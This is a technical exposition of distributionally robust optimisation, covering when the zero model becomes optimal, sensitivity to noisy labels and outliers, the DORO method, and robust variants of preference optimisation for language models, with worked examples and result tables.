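Data are linearly separable if some $\theta$ gives every example a positive margin. The average margin for that $\theta$ is then positive under any weights, so balanced shares do not exist and the zero model is not optimal at any radius. If the data are not separable, balanced shares exist by Gordan's theorem from linear algebra. For KL and chi-squared, the threshold is then no higher than the radius at which the ball contains every reweighting.

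A single record can determine whether a threshold exists. Suppose one feature agrees with the label in 999 of 1,000 examples. The KL threshold is then 2.76, and at a radius of 2.30, which protects a 10% group, the model's confidence has already fallen to 57%. If the last record agreed too, the data would be separable and there would be no threshold.

A fully flexible model can choose a separate score for each distinct input, so the labels have to balance at every input that keeps any weight. They cannot balance on a finite training set where no two examples share the same features, because each input has only one label. This case includes the large networks in the previous section, which can fit every training label.

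The threshold returns if the flexible model faces a whole population in which labels are uncertain. Let $\eta(x)$ be the probability of the label $+1$ given features $x$. Balanced weights split the new probability $Q(x)$ equally between the labels, at a KL divergence of

$$\sum_x Q(x)\Big[\log\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}-\log\big(2\sqrt{\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))}\big)\Big].$$

This is smallest when $Q(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)\cdot2\sqrt{\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))}$, which gives

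$$\rho^*=-\log\,\mathbb{E}_P\Big[2\sqrt{\eta(x)(1-\eta(x))}\Big].$$

If every input has a 90% majority label, the threshold is $-\log 0.6$, or 0.51, as before. If half the inputs have certain labels and the rest still have a 90% majority, the threshold rises only to 1.20, because the adversary can move weight to the uncertain half. Beyond that radius the zero model is optimal, but so is a model that outputs zero on the uncertain inputs and is confidently correct on the certain ones. Both have the same worst-case loss, so the objective does not favor the more informative model.

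When every input has a 90% majority label and the KL radius exceeds 0.51, the only robust solution with logistic loss has a score of zero everywhere. According to the theorem of Hu and colleagues, some robust solution predicts the Bayes class everywhere, but the zero model does so only if ties are broken in favour of that class. The proof rules out a worst case that gives another label more weight than the Bayes label, but it allows a 50/50 split. It therefore establishes only that the robust model never scores the wrong label above the Bayes label. Below a radius of 0.51, the theorem holds without a tie-breaking rule, even if the model's confidence is barely above 50%.

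### The same outcome in a Wasserstein ball

The Jensen argument applies however the uncertainty set measures distance, so the zero model is optimal whenever the set contains a balanced distribution. Frogner, Claici and colleagues (2019) observed this outcome in *Incorporating Unlabeled Data into Distributionally-Robust Learning* with a different kind of ball, the Wasserstein ball. Its adversary can change an example's features or label, so separable training data offer no protection, and its radii are not comparable with those above.

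In one experiment, a robust logistic regression was trained on 20 labelled examples from the Wisconsin breast cancer dataset while the ball was gradually widened. The model's highest confidence on any input fell to 0.5 at a radius much smaller than the distance from the 20 examples to the test data. The radius that gave the best predictions on the test data was about 1% of that distance.

A trainer who picks the radius by cross-validation, as is common, will therefore tend to pick a ball that excludes the true distribution. The small ball improves predictions by acting as a regulariser, but the worst-case guarantee does not cover the population the model will be used on. On several datasets, Frogner and colleagues also found that the trained model did badly on some distributions slightly outside the ball.

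To fix this, they keep the ball large but remove unrealistic distributions from it. They assume that the trainer has plenty of unlabelled data and require every distribution in the set to have the same feature distribution as those data. They also limit the share of each label. This is the reverse of a marginal ball, because the adversary can change only how the labels depend on the features, within the Wasserstein radius.

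The experiments used 14 real datasets, with each radius set just large enough to include the true distribution. On all but one dataset, the standard method gave both classes equal probability with every training set tested, up to 1,000 labelled examples. Its guarantee was also uninformative, ensuring only that the model would give the correct label a probability of at least one half. With the extra constraints, the method produced informative classifiers and better guarantees on every dataset, at training sizes where the standard method failed. This held even when the limits on the label shares were only 95% confidence intervals estimated from the labelled sample. Exact label shares gave useful guarantees with fewer labelled examples.

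The extra constraints also kept predictive performance flat as the radius grew, until confidence suddenly dropped. Frogner and colleagues suggest choosing the largest radius that keeps confidence above a set level. Requiring a median confidence of 0.7 on the unlabelled data often gave a ball large enough to include the true distribution. The method depends on the unlabelled data resembling the data the model will be used on. Each training step takes time proportional to the number of labelled examples.

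Sometimes no radius includes the true distribution and excludes misleading ones. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Incomparable Spaces*, Chen, Shi and Soh (2026) estimate a distribution along a curve from 40 observations and draw a Wasserstein ball around the estimate. The true distribution lies at a squared distance of 0.0340 from the estimate. A misleading alternative that leaves out almost a third of the curve lies at 0.0333, so every ball that includes the true distribution also includes the alternative. A ball based on a different distance, which compares the distances between pairs of points within each distribution, can include the true distribution and exclude the alternative.

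### The debate over minimising the maximum loss

When a divergence ball contains every reweighting, DRO minimises the largest loss in the training set. Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler (2016) recommend this objective on its own merits in *Minimizing the Maximal Loss*, starting from a problem in which some available model classifies everything correctly. A model with a low average error can still fail on every rare case, such as the blond men in CelebA, but a model with a maximum error below 1 classifies every training example correctly.

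They also argue that learning the rare cases may take few examples. In face detection, typical photographs eliminate most wrong rules, leaving a few that differ in whether they require eyes, a nose, a mouth or skin colour. A watermelon can distinguish between these, since it is shaped like a face but has no nose or mouth. If every remaining wrong rule fails on at least an eighth of the rare cases, a modest number of rare cases is enough to eliminate them all.

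Their experiment used about 274,000 image crops, 28,000 of them faces. Their algorithm draws half its training examples at random and the other half mostly from those with high losses. It reached zero training error within 30 passes over the data and a test error of 0.14%. After 14,000 passes, ordinary training still had a training error of 0.13% and a test error of 0.35%. With so few examples still misclassified, most of its steps used images the network already classified correctly.

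However, Shalev-Shwartz and Wexler first trained a network on the images and discarded every image it misclassified, to make sure that a perfect model existed. This step would also have removed many wrong labels. The experiment therefore supports using the maximum loss on data that a model can fit perfectly, where the zero-model problem cannot arise.

They acknowledge that a single outlier can otherwise make the solution trivial. One of their fixes is to train on a random subsample small enough that it probably contains no outliers. In their worked example, keeping the chance of failure below 3% requires about 4,600 rare examples for every outlier.

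Fan, Lyu and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Average Top-k Loss*, tested the objective without such filtering. They trained linear classifiers on eight benchmark datasets, using both logistic and hinge loss. Minimising the average loss gave a lower test error than minimising the maximum in every case. On Spambase, a collection of emails, the test error with logistic loss was 8.4% for the average and 21.3% for the maximum. They recommend a compromise, minimising the average of the $k$ largest losses, which is CVaR with $\alpha=k/n$. With $k$ chosen on validation data and logistic loss, this improved on the average loss on seven datasets and tied on Spambase, where the best choice was the ordinary average.

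Fan and colleagues prove that, with an unrestricted model, CVaR training keeps the Bayes class if $\alpha$ is greater than the lowest achievable expected loss, with losses scaled so that a score of zero has a loss of 1. For hinge loss this limit is twice the Bayes error. In the example with 90% agreement, the Bayes error is 0.1, so the limit is 0.2, which matches the zero-model threshold found above. For logistic loss the limit is about 0.47, which is stricter than the example needs. They also prove that, for losses that fall as the margin grows, training can keep the Bayes class only if $\alpha$ is at least the Bayes error (leaving aside inputs where both labels are equally likely). The maximum loss corresponds to $\alpha=1/n$, which falls below any positive Bayes error once the dataset is large enough.

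The two sides disagree less than their recommendations suggest, because minimising the maximum loss can help when the labels are clean and the model can fit them all, but fails when some labels are unpredictable. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (2025) minimises the highest average loss across training environments, such as different sources of data, rather than the highest loss on any single example. If each environment contains many examples, one mislabelled example has little effect on which environment has the highest average loss.

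## Noisy labels and outliers in the worst case

To protect a group that makes up a fraction $\alpha$ of the data, the uncertainty set must include the distribution of that group alone. If the set is defined by an f-divergence, it then also includes the distribution of any other subset of the same size. One such subset consists of the examples that the model fits worst, many of which may have wrong labels.

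### How much weight the noise receives

Suppose a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples have wrong labels, and that these examples have the highest losses. CVaR gives each of the worst examples a weight of $1/\alpha$, so the noise receives a share of

$$\epsilon\cdot\frac1\alpha=\frac{\epsilon}{\alpha}$$

of the total weight, or all of it if $\epsilon\ge\alpha$. With 5% noise and a 10% group, the share is one half. In a training set of 1,000 examples, the worst 100 split the weight equally. Fifty of them are mislabelled, which leaves room for only 50 of the group's 100 members, even if the group has the next-highest losses.

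With a larger $\alpha$, the worst case can include the whole group. At $\alpha=0.15$, the group has two thirds of the weight and the noise has one third. This ratio is the same as under ERM, where the group has 10% of the weight and the noise has 5%. If every mislabelled example has a higher loss than every member of the group, no radius or f-divergence can improve the ratio, because the adversary's weights never fall as the loss rises. In that case, DRO can raise the group's weight only relative to the easy examples.

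KL and chi-squared balls have no cap on individual weights, so the noise can receive more than $\epsilon/\alpha$. The table uses the smallest set of each type that includes every 10% group, and gives the largest share of the weight that the adversary can put on the noise. (The calculation is the one used earlier for a fixed classifier's worst-case error rate, with mislabelled examples in place of mistakes.)

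| Noise in the data | CVaR, $\alpha=0.1$ | Chi-squared, $\rho=9$ | KL, $\rho=2.30$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 31% | 64% |
| 5% | 50% | 70% | 89% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A correctly labelled example can have as high a loss as a mislabelled one. If a model is 95% sure that a blond man has dark hair, its loss on his photograph is 3.00. Its loss is the same on a dark-haired woman whom an annotator marked as blond, if it is equally sure that her hair is dark. As the model learns to recognise blond men, their losses fall, but no general rule about hair lowers the loss on the wrong label. The adversary therefore moves more weight to the mislabelled examples as the model improves on blond men. A very large network can eventually memorise the wrong label too, but by then all the training losses are close to zero.

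### Removing and adding bad labels

Several researchers had warned that DRO is sensitive to outliers, including Hu and colleagues, and Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt in *Generalized resilience and robust statistics*. In *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues tested the explanation by changing the data. They used COMPAS, a collection of criminal records, to predict whether a person would reoffend within two years. The training set had 5,049 records, grouped by race (white or not) and by sex, so each person belonged to two of the four groups.

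On the original data, a small neural network trained with CVaR or chi-squared DRO was less accurate than one trained with ERM, both on average and in the worst group. Its accuracy also jumped up and down from one epoch (a full pass through the training data) to the next. The training loss fell steadily, so the optimiser was working.

They then removed suspected outliers by training a model with ERM, deleting the 200 training records with the highest losses, and repeating this with a fresh model. Five rounds removed 1,000 records and left 4,049. On this smaller set, both DRO methods became stable and more accurate than ERM. Finally, they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random. ERM's accuracy changed only slightly, but both DRO methods became inaccurate and unstable again.

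The data-cleaning half of the experiment is less convincing than the other half. The cleaning step removed a fifth of the data purely because a model fitted it badly. ERM was right about only 69% of people in the test set, so many of the deleted records probably belonged to people who simply behaved differently from what the model predicted. Some may have belonged to a group that the model served badly. Zhai concedes in his 2025 thesis that the deleted records are "not 100% outliers". Deleting the hardest fifth could also make training smoother whether or not those records were wrong.

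Flipping labels avoids this ambiguity, because the experimenters know which labels they changed. The results are good evidence that wrong labels harm DRO more than ERM. Zhai and colleagues set $\alpha=0.5$ in their main COMPAS comparison, where noisy examples that make up 20% of the data can receive up to 40% of the CVaR weight, twice their share under ERM.

### Discarding the highest losses first

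Their remedy is distributional and outlier robust optimisation (DORO), which ignores the examples with the very highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. It assumes that the training distribution is a mixture,

$$P=(1-\epsilon)P_0+\epsilon N,$$

where $P_0$ is the clean distribution and $N$ can be anything. This is Huber's contamination model, a standard one in robust statistics. The trainer doesn't know $P_0$, so DORO uses the most favourable candidate. Among all distributions $P'$ that could have produced $P$ after contamination, it picks the one with the lowest worst-case loss:

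$$R_\epsilon(\theta)=\inf_{P'}\Big\{\sup_{Q:\,D_f(Q\|P')\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\;:\;P=(1-\epsilon)P'+\epsilon N'\text{ for some }N'\Big\}.$$

The best $P'$ is what remains after deleting the fraction $\epsilon$ of the data with the highest losses. That leads to a simple training procedure:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ examples and compute their losses under the current model.
2. Sort the losses and drop the $\lfloor\epsilon n\rfloor$ highest.
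3. Find the threshold $\eta$ that minimises the dual objective on the remaining examples. For CVaR this objective is $\eta+\frac{1}{\alpha(n-\lfloor\epsilon n\rfloor)}\sum(\ell_i-\eta)_+$.
4. Hold $\eta$ fixed and take one gradient step on the model's parameters.
5. Repeat with a new batch, ranking its examples by their losses under the updated model.

In the ten-example data set from earlier, CVaR with $\alpha=0.2$ splits the weight equally between the hard, valid example and the mislabelled one. DORO with $\epsilon=0.1$ drops the mislabelled example and takes the worst 20% of the other nine, or 1.8 examples. The hard example gets 56% of the weight, and the easy ones share the rest. With $\epsilon=0.2$, DORO also drops the hard example and trains only on the easy ones.

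Unlike the COMPAS cleaning, DORO needs no retraining, and it can use an example again if that example's loss falls. It also works on streaming data.

### Results on three datasets

Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS and two larger datasets, CelebA and CivilComments. The CelebA task was again to recognise blond hair, and they defined 16 overlapping groups by combining hair colour with eight attributes, such as male, old or wavy-haired. The CivilComments task is to classify online comments as toxic or not, with 269,038 comments for training. Its 16 groups combine toxicity with eight identities that a comment may mention, such as Muslim or female. The table gives test accuracy in percent. The average for CVaR with DORO on CelebA comes from Zhai's thesis.

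| Method | COMPAS: average | Worst group | CelebA: average | Worst group | CivilComments: average | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69.3 | 68.8 | 95.0 | 53.9 | 92.0 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.5 | 68.2 | 82.8 | 66.4 | 89.1 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.4 | 69.1 | 92.9 | 72.2 | 90.5 | 68.0 |
| Chi-squared | 67.9 | 67.3 | 83.9 | 67.8 | 90.1 | 65.6 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 69.6 | 69.2 | 82.2 | 68.3 | 90.1 | 67.2 |

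The effect was largest on CelebA, where CVaR raised worst-group accuracy by 12.5 points over ERM but lowered average accuracy by about as much. DORO added almost six more points in the worst group and recovered most of the lost average accuracy. On CivilComments, CVaR alone was no better than ERM in the worst group. DORO was 3.4 points better than ERM, although the 95% confidence intervals overlap (±2.1 points for DORO and ±2.5 for ERM). The gains on COMPAS were less than half a point.

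The CelebA comparison uses the best $\alpha$ for each method, which was 0.1 for CVaR and 0.2 for CVaR with DORO. At $\alpha = 0.2$, CVaR's worst-group accuracy was 49.9%, lower than ERM's. At the same $\alpha$, DORO raised that accuracy by 22 points by discarding 0.5% of each batch, or two images out of 400.

DORO also made training steadier than CVaR alone, but accuracy still varied much more than with ERM. On CelebA, Zhai and colleagues measured the standard deviation of test accuracy across the epochs of a training run. For average accuracy, it was 0.7 points with ERM, 11.5 with CVaR, and 4.0 with CVaR and DORO combined. For worst-group accuracy, it was 8.6, 21.5 and 16.8, respectively. When accuracy varies this much, the result depends heavily on which epoch's model the trainer keeps.

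### Choosing a model without group labels

Zhai and colleagues kept the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on a validation set. They acknowledge that this is impossible without group labels, so they repeated the CelebA experiment with selection rules that do not need them. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy of the selected model, in percent.

| Method | Selected with group labels | Selected by highest average accuracy | Selected by lowest CVaR |
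|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 53.9 | 45.8 | 44.8 |
| CVaR, $\alpha=0.2$ | 49.9 | 39.3 | 38.7 |
| CVaR with DORO | 72.2 | 45.4 | 39.8 |
| Chi-squared | 63.4 | 20.7 | 21.4 |
| Chi-squared with DORO | 65.4 | 22.1 | 29.8 |

Without group labels, DORO's 18-point advantage over ERM disappeared. The chi-squared methods, which had beaten ERM by about ten points, fell at least 15 points behind it. Selecting models by the DORO objective gave similar results.

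CVaR is only an upper bound on the worst group's loss, so the model with the lowest bound need not have the lowest loss on that group. The ranking result of Hu and colleagues is a more basic obstacle, because it shows that models with a lower ordinary error rate also have a lower worst-case error rate. So for any selection rule that ignores groups, picking the most accurate model would have done at least as well for some groups.

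Zhai and colleagues conclude that DRO needs better rules for selecting models, not that it is inferior to ERM, and Zhai still called model selection an open problem in 2025. Their results show that DORO produces good models at some point during training, but a trainer without group labels currently has no reliable way to recognise them.

### When the discarded examples are the minority

DORO cannot distinguish a mislabelled example from an example in a group the model predicts poorly if both have very high losses. The smallest CelebA group, blond men, makes up 0.85% of the training images, or an average of about 3.4 images in a batch of 400. DORO drops two images per batch at $\epsilon=0.005$ and four at $\epsilon=0.01$. If blond men had the highest losses, the larger setting would remove all of them from most batches. The model would get no training signal from them in those batches, so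 their losses would stay high and DORO would keep dropping them.

The high worst-group accuracy suggests that this did not happen at $\epsilon=0.005$. Worst-group accuracy fell as Zhai and colleagues raised $\epsilon$ further. They conjecture that the best setting reflects the true amount of noise in CelebA, about 0.5%. But accuracy would also peak at 0.005 if larger values of $\epsilon$ started removing blond men, so we can't tell from this experiment how noisy the labels are.

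*Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (Bariletto, Nguyen and Ho, 2025) combines a Bayesian form of DRO with a filter for observations that fit poorly, and any such filter has the same difficulty.

Zhai and colleagues prove that the difficulty is unavoidable when the learner has only the data. The following example adds numbers to their construction. A lender is choosing between two models and wants a low CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ on the clean population. Model A has a loss of 0 on 95% of applicants and 4 on the other 5%. Model B has a loss of 1 on every applicant.

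If the 5% are real people, the worst tenth under model A has an average loss of 2, so model B is better. If the 5% are clerical errors, model A has a loss of 0 on every real applicant, so it is better. The training data are identical in both cases, so whichever model the lender picks will be worse than the other by 1 in one of them. DORO with $\epsilon=0.05$ discards the 5% and picks model A.

There is also an upper limit on how wrong DORO can be. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model that minimises the DORO objective, and let $\sigma$ be the $2k$-th root of the average of $\ell^{2k}$ for this model on clean data. Then

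$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\theta)-\min_\theta\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta)\;\le\;\frac{2k}{2k-1}\cdot\frac{\sigma}{\alpha}\Big(\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}\Big)^{1-\frac{1}{2k}},$$

with CVaR measured on the clean distribution. For chi-squared the error shrinks more slowly, like $\epsilon^{1/2-1/(2k)}$. The two-model construction shows that no learner can improve on these rates in the least favourable case.

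With 5% noise and a 10% group, the bound is weak. If we assume only a finite second moment ($k=1$), the right-hand side is $4.6\sigma$, but a nonnegative loss with that second moment cannot have a CVaR above $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha=3.2\sigma$. For a 10% group, the bound is informative only when the noise is below about 2.4%. If losses have a maximum, letting $k$ grow bounds the error at 0.53 times that maximum, which is close to the noise share of one half from the start of this section.

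A second guarantee bounds the worst-off group's average loss by the larger of three times the DORO objective and $3\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}/\alpha$. With the same $\epsilon = 5\%$ and $\alpha = 10\%$, the bound is at least $6.9\sigma$, so this guarantee is uninformative too.

Heavy-tailed losses can make the choice of model fragile even if every label is correct. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single observation can change which model has the lowest CVaR on the training data, even when one model is clearly best for the population. The probability of such a change shrinks only polynomially with the sample size.

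For contaminated data, one method caps very large losses, splits the data into blocks, averages the losses within each block and takes the median of those averages. A few extreme losses can spoil only a few blocks, so they have little effect on the median. Part of the method's error shrinks as the sample grows, but more data cannot remove the part caused by contamination.

### Corruption before training and change after it

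Robust statistics takes the opposite approach to DRO. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, attribute the difference to timing. DRO guards against changes that happen after the trainer has chosen a model, such as a new population of applicants, while robust statistics deals with corruption that happened earlier, during data collection.

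If the data distribution changes after training, the trainer has to prepare for the worst possible change, so distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) minimises the highest expected loss over the uncertainty set.

If the corruption has already happened, the trainer can try to undo it. Blanchet and colleagues define a rectification set $\mathcal{R}(P)$, which contains the distributions that the clean data might have had. The trainer then picks the model and the clean distribution that fit each other best:

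$$\min_\theta\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal{R}(P)}\;\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)].$$

Suppose a lender summarises ten applicants' incomes with a single number, using squared error as the loss. Nine applicants earn 30,000, and the tenth applicant's recorded income is 300,000. ERM gives the mean, 57,000. A robust statistician who allows for one bad record deletes the largest income and reports 30,000. DRO with a ball that contains every reweighting gives the midpoint, 165,000, because that minimises the largest error.

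If the tenth record has a misplaced decimal point, 30,000 is exactly right and 165,000 is far too high. If the record is correct and high earners may become common next year, 165,000 is never off by more than 135,000, while 30,000 could be off by 270,000. The lender can't determine which situation applies from the ten numbers alone.

DORO combines the two approaches. It first chooses a clean distribution $P'$ optimistically, then chooses a shift away from it pessimistically. In 2018, Hashimoto and co-authors asked whether an algorithm can be both fair to unknown groups and robust to outliers. Zhai and colleagues offer DORO as a positive answer, though their own lower bound limits it. The combination works if the noise has higher losses than the group and the trainer has a good idea of how much noise there is.

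### Noisy preferences in language-model training

The same conflict arises when developers train language models on human preferences. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), each training example is a prompt with two responses, one of which an annotator preferred. Let $\nu$ be the probability that the current model assigns to the recorded preference. The loss is $-\log\nu$, so it is high when the model assigns a low probability to the annotator's choice. This may happen because the annotator made a mistake, or because the annotator belongs to a minority whose preferences the model has not learned.

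*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that collecting more data won't remove this kind of noise. People's preferences are subjective, and the same annotator can give different answers on different days.

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, applied KL reweighting to preference pairs and measured its sensitivity to noise. They call their method Dr. DPO and describe it as optimising against the worst case. The formula does the reverse. It looks for the distribution in the KL ball with the highest expected log-likelihood, which is the one with the lowest expected loss. With a fixed temperature, the two objectives are

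$$\text{Dr. DPO: }\;-\beta'\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\beta'},\qquad\text{worst case: }\;\lambda\log\frac1n\sum_i e^{\ell_i/\lambda}.$$

Dr. DPO gives more weight to pairs with low losses. In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, a correct pair has a loss of 0.1 and a flipped pair 1.0. With $\beta'=0.1$, the correct pair receives practically all the weight, whereas a worst-case adversary at the same temperature would give practically all of it to the flipped pair.

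The direction of the reweighting matters a great deal for noisy pairs. In ordinary DPO, a pair's pull on the model is proportional to $1-\nu$, where $\nu$ is the probability the model gives the recorded preference. A pair with $\nu=10\%$ therefore pulls nine times as hard as one with $\nu=90\%$. Dr. DPO with $\beta'=1$, the default, multiplies this pull by $\nu$, so the two pairs pull equally. Worst-case KL reweighting with $\lambda=1$ divides it by $\nu$ instead, so the 10% pair pulls 81 times as hard.

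Wu and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, on about 170,000 dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They swapped the preferred and rejected responses in up to 40% of the training pairs. The table shows the percentage of test pairs on which the trained model favoured the annotator's preferred response. rDPO corrects the loss for an assumed rate of flipped labels.

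| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 63.6 | 62.3 | 61.3 | 58.5 | 55.2 |
| rDPO | 64.4 | 62.7 | 62.5 | 60.6 | 57.1 |
| Dr. DPO | 66.2 | 65.4 | 64.2 | 62.7 | 58.8 |

Dr. DPO was the most accurate at every noise level. Its lead over DPO was 2.6 points without added noise and 2.9 to 4.1 points with it, so the reweighting did more to raise accuracy at every noise level than to slow its decline as noise increased. Wu and colleagues think the reweighting helped on the unmodified data because some of those labels were already wrong.

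They also used GPT-4 to judge whether the model's responses were better than the preferred ones in the dataset. With 40% of labels flipped, DPO's win rate fell from 54.4% to 49.0%, while Dr. DPO's rose from 56.7% to 61.7%. There is no obvious reason why wrong labels should improve a model's responses, so the accuracy figures are probably more reliable.

These experiments support the optimistic approach of robust statistics over DRO's worst-case approach. A model trained with the optimistic approach learns less from pairs whose labels conflict with its current predictions, whether those labels come from careless annotators or from a minority with different preferences. Experiments that flip labels at random can't show the harm to minorities, because the flips affect all groups alike.

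The optimistic approach also fails if the model is confidently wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that train on their own answers. For each question, the model produces many answers and treats the most common one as correct. When the vote is close, the paper's method shifts weight more sharply towards pairs that the model already satisfies. Across six benchmarks and five models, this method matched or beat the strongest competing method in 24 of 30 cases.

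Their analysis also identifies an error that this reweighting can't fix, which is a decisive vote for a wrong answer, because it looks just as reliable as a decisive vote for a right one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model is right 70% of the time. With 33 sampled answers, the probability that the majority is wrong is at most 7%. If the model is right only 30% of the time, that probability is at least 93%, and sampling more answers raises it further.

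The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a version of DPO that uses the worst case to protect against changes in whose preferences the data represent, for example across regions or languages. The adversary concentrates on pairs with a high loss, and the survey lists systematically wrong preference labels as one of the method's limitations.

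Other methods let the adversary change the preference labels. *TPO* (2026) combines this with protection against changes in the distribution of prompts and in the weights of different groups. At the label level, the adversary can flip at most a fraction $\rho$ of the label probability within each pair. Let $m=\log\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}$ be the margin by which the model favours the recorded preference. A flip changes the loss from $\log(1+e^{-m})$ to $\log(1+e^{m})$, an increase of $m$, so the worst-case loss is

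$$\log(1+e^{-m})+\rho\max(m,0).$$

This is lowest when $\nu=1-\rho$. With $\rho=0.1$, training does not push the model's confidence in any preference above 90%. If the model's preference differs from the recorded label, $m$ is negative and the extra term is zero. Label flipping therefore leaves a mislabelled pair with the same influence on training as in ordinary DPO, although the adversary can still change the distribution of prompts and the group weights.

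*Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) applies label uncertainty to rankings of several responses instead of pairs, and limits how far the distribution over rankings can move in total variation. In its experiments, the method largely kept its performance on clean labels and was more robust to noisy ones.

Some methods use information from outside the training loss. Filtered DPO, described in *PORT* (2026), scores both responses in each pair with a separately trained reward model and drops the pair if the preferred response doesn't score sufficiently higher than the rejected one. Unlike DORO, this filter can keep a pair that the current model gets badly wrong, provided the reward model's scores match the annotator's choice. But if the reward model has also failed to learn a minority's preferences, the filter will remove the pairs that reflect them.

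## Shifts in the features alone and in features and labels together

An adversary that can shift features and labels together can upweight people who, by chance, had outcomes to which the model gave low probability, even if every label is correct. It can't do this if it can shift only the features, because the distribution of labels given features then stays fixed. The uncertainty set for feature shifts is therefore less pessimistic, but its worst case is harder to estimate and can still be a population that will never occur in practice.

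### Observed loss and expected loss

For CVaR, the two worst cases differ only in where the averaging over labels happens:

$$\text{joint: }\;\inf_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\big]\Big\},\qquad \text{marginal: }\;\inf_\eta\Big\{\eta+\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]-\eta)_+\big]\Big\}.$$

The joint formula cuts off each observed loss at the threshold $\eta$ and then averages. The marginal formula first averages the loss over everyone with features $x$ and cuts off afterwards. Because $(\cdot)_+$ is convex, Jensen's inequality gives

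$$(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]-\eta)_+\;\le\;\mathbb{E}\big[(\ell-\eta)_+\mid x\big],$$

so the joint value is never smaller. The same ordering holds for any f-divergence, since every distribution in a marginal ball also lies in the joint ball of the same radius.

The joint and marginal values are equal when some joint worst case gives equal weight to all examples with the same features. This always holds if the features determine the label, and it can also hold when labels are random. For example, if the loss is 2 or 3 on every rural applicant and 0 or 1 on everyone else, and rural applicants make up exactly a fraction $\alpha$, both worst cases consist of the rural applicants. Usually the gap is large. For the 100 nearly identical loan applicants, the joint CVaR at $\alpha=0.1$ is 1.52 and the marginal CVaR is 0.20.

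Classifiers with the same worst-case error rate over a joint ball can have different rates over a marginal ball. The two lending models are each wrong about 10% of applicants, one at random and the other on every member of a minority. At $\alpha=0.1$, the joint worst-case error rate is 100% for both. If the features identify the minority, the marginal worst-case error rate is 10% for the model with random errors and 100% for the other.

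### A line through the origin

Duchi and colleagues illustrate the difference with a regression problem that has one feature. For 15% of the data, $x$ is uniform between $-1$ and 0 and the outcome is exactly $|x|$. For the other 85%, $x$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and the outcome is $x$ plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. The model is a line through the origin, $\theta x$, and the loss is the absolute error. The best slope is $-1$ for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$.

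The following table gives the best slope for each method at $\alpha=0.15$. The last two columns apply both worst-case measures to all three lines.

| Method | Slope | Average loss, left | Average loss, right | Marginal worst case | Joint worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.04 | 1.87 |
| Joint DRO | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 1.06 | 1.86 |
| Marginal DRO | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.85 | 1.00 | 1.93 |

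Joint DRO fits the minority on the left slightly worse than ERM does. Its adversary puts about 85% of the weight on points on the right with large noise, which leaves the left with 15%, the same as its share of the data. The marginal adversary can't weight points by their noise. It puts a third of the weight on the far left, where the line is most wrong, and the rest on the far right, where a flatter line predicts too low. Marginal DRO chooses the line at which the opposing effects of these two groups on the slope balance.

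(Duchi and colleagues describe the solutions more roughly, with ERM at a slope of 1 and the most uniform model near 0. The ordering is the same, but with noise this large the improvement in the marginal worst case is only about 4%.)

They also say that the noise level does not affect the marginal worst case, which is true of luck among people with the same features but not if one region of the feature space is noisier than another. Suppose the noise on the right had a standard deviation of 3. The expected loss there would be at least 2.4 whatever the slope, while no point on the left has a loss above 2 for slopes between $-1$ and 1. The marginal adversary would then put all its weight on the right, and marginal DRO would choose a slope of 1. ERM would choose a slope of about 0, which halves the loss on the left. A marginal adversary can therefore still put its weight on people who are merely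 hard to predict, because expected loss includes the part that no model can remove.

### Weights that vary smoothly with the features

The marginal formula requires the expected loss at each $x$, which a training set rarely provides. If several annotators label each example, the trainer can estimate it by averaging the loss over their labels. With $n$ examples and $m$ labels for each, Duchi and colleagues show that the error in the estimated worst case is at most of order $n^{-1/2}+m^{-1/2}$. This averaging isn't possible for data such as loan defaults, where each applicant has only one outcome.

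Their way around this starts from the identity

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(\mathbb{E}[\ell\mid x]-\eta)_+\big]=\sup_{0\le h(x)\le1}\mathbb{E}\big[h(x)\,(\ell-\eta)\big].$$

The function $h$ is the adversary's choice of which feature values to include. The right-hand side contains only observed losses, and because $h$ depends on $x$ alone, random variation in the loss at the same $x$ averages out. On a finite training set, however, usually no two examples share the same features. The adversary can then set $h=1$ for each example whose loss is above $\eta$ and $h=0$ for the rest, as the joint adversary does, so without a further restriction, marginal DRO on such data is equivalent to joint DRO.

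Duchi and colleagues therefore require similar examples to get similar weights:

$$|h(x_i)-h(x_j)|\le L\,\|x_i-x_j\|.$$

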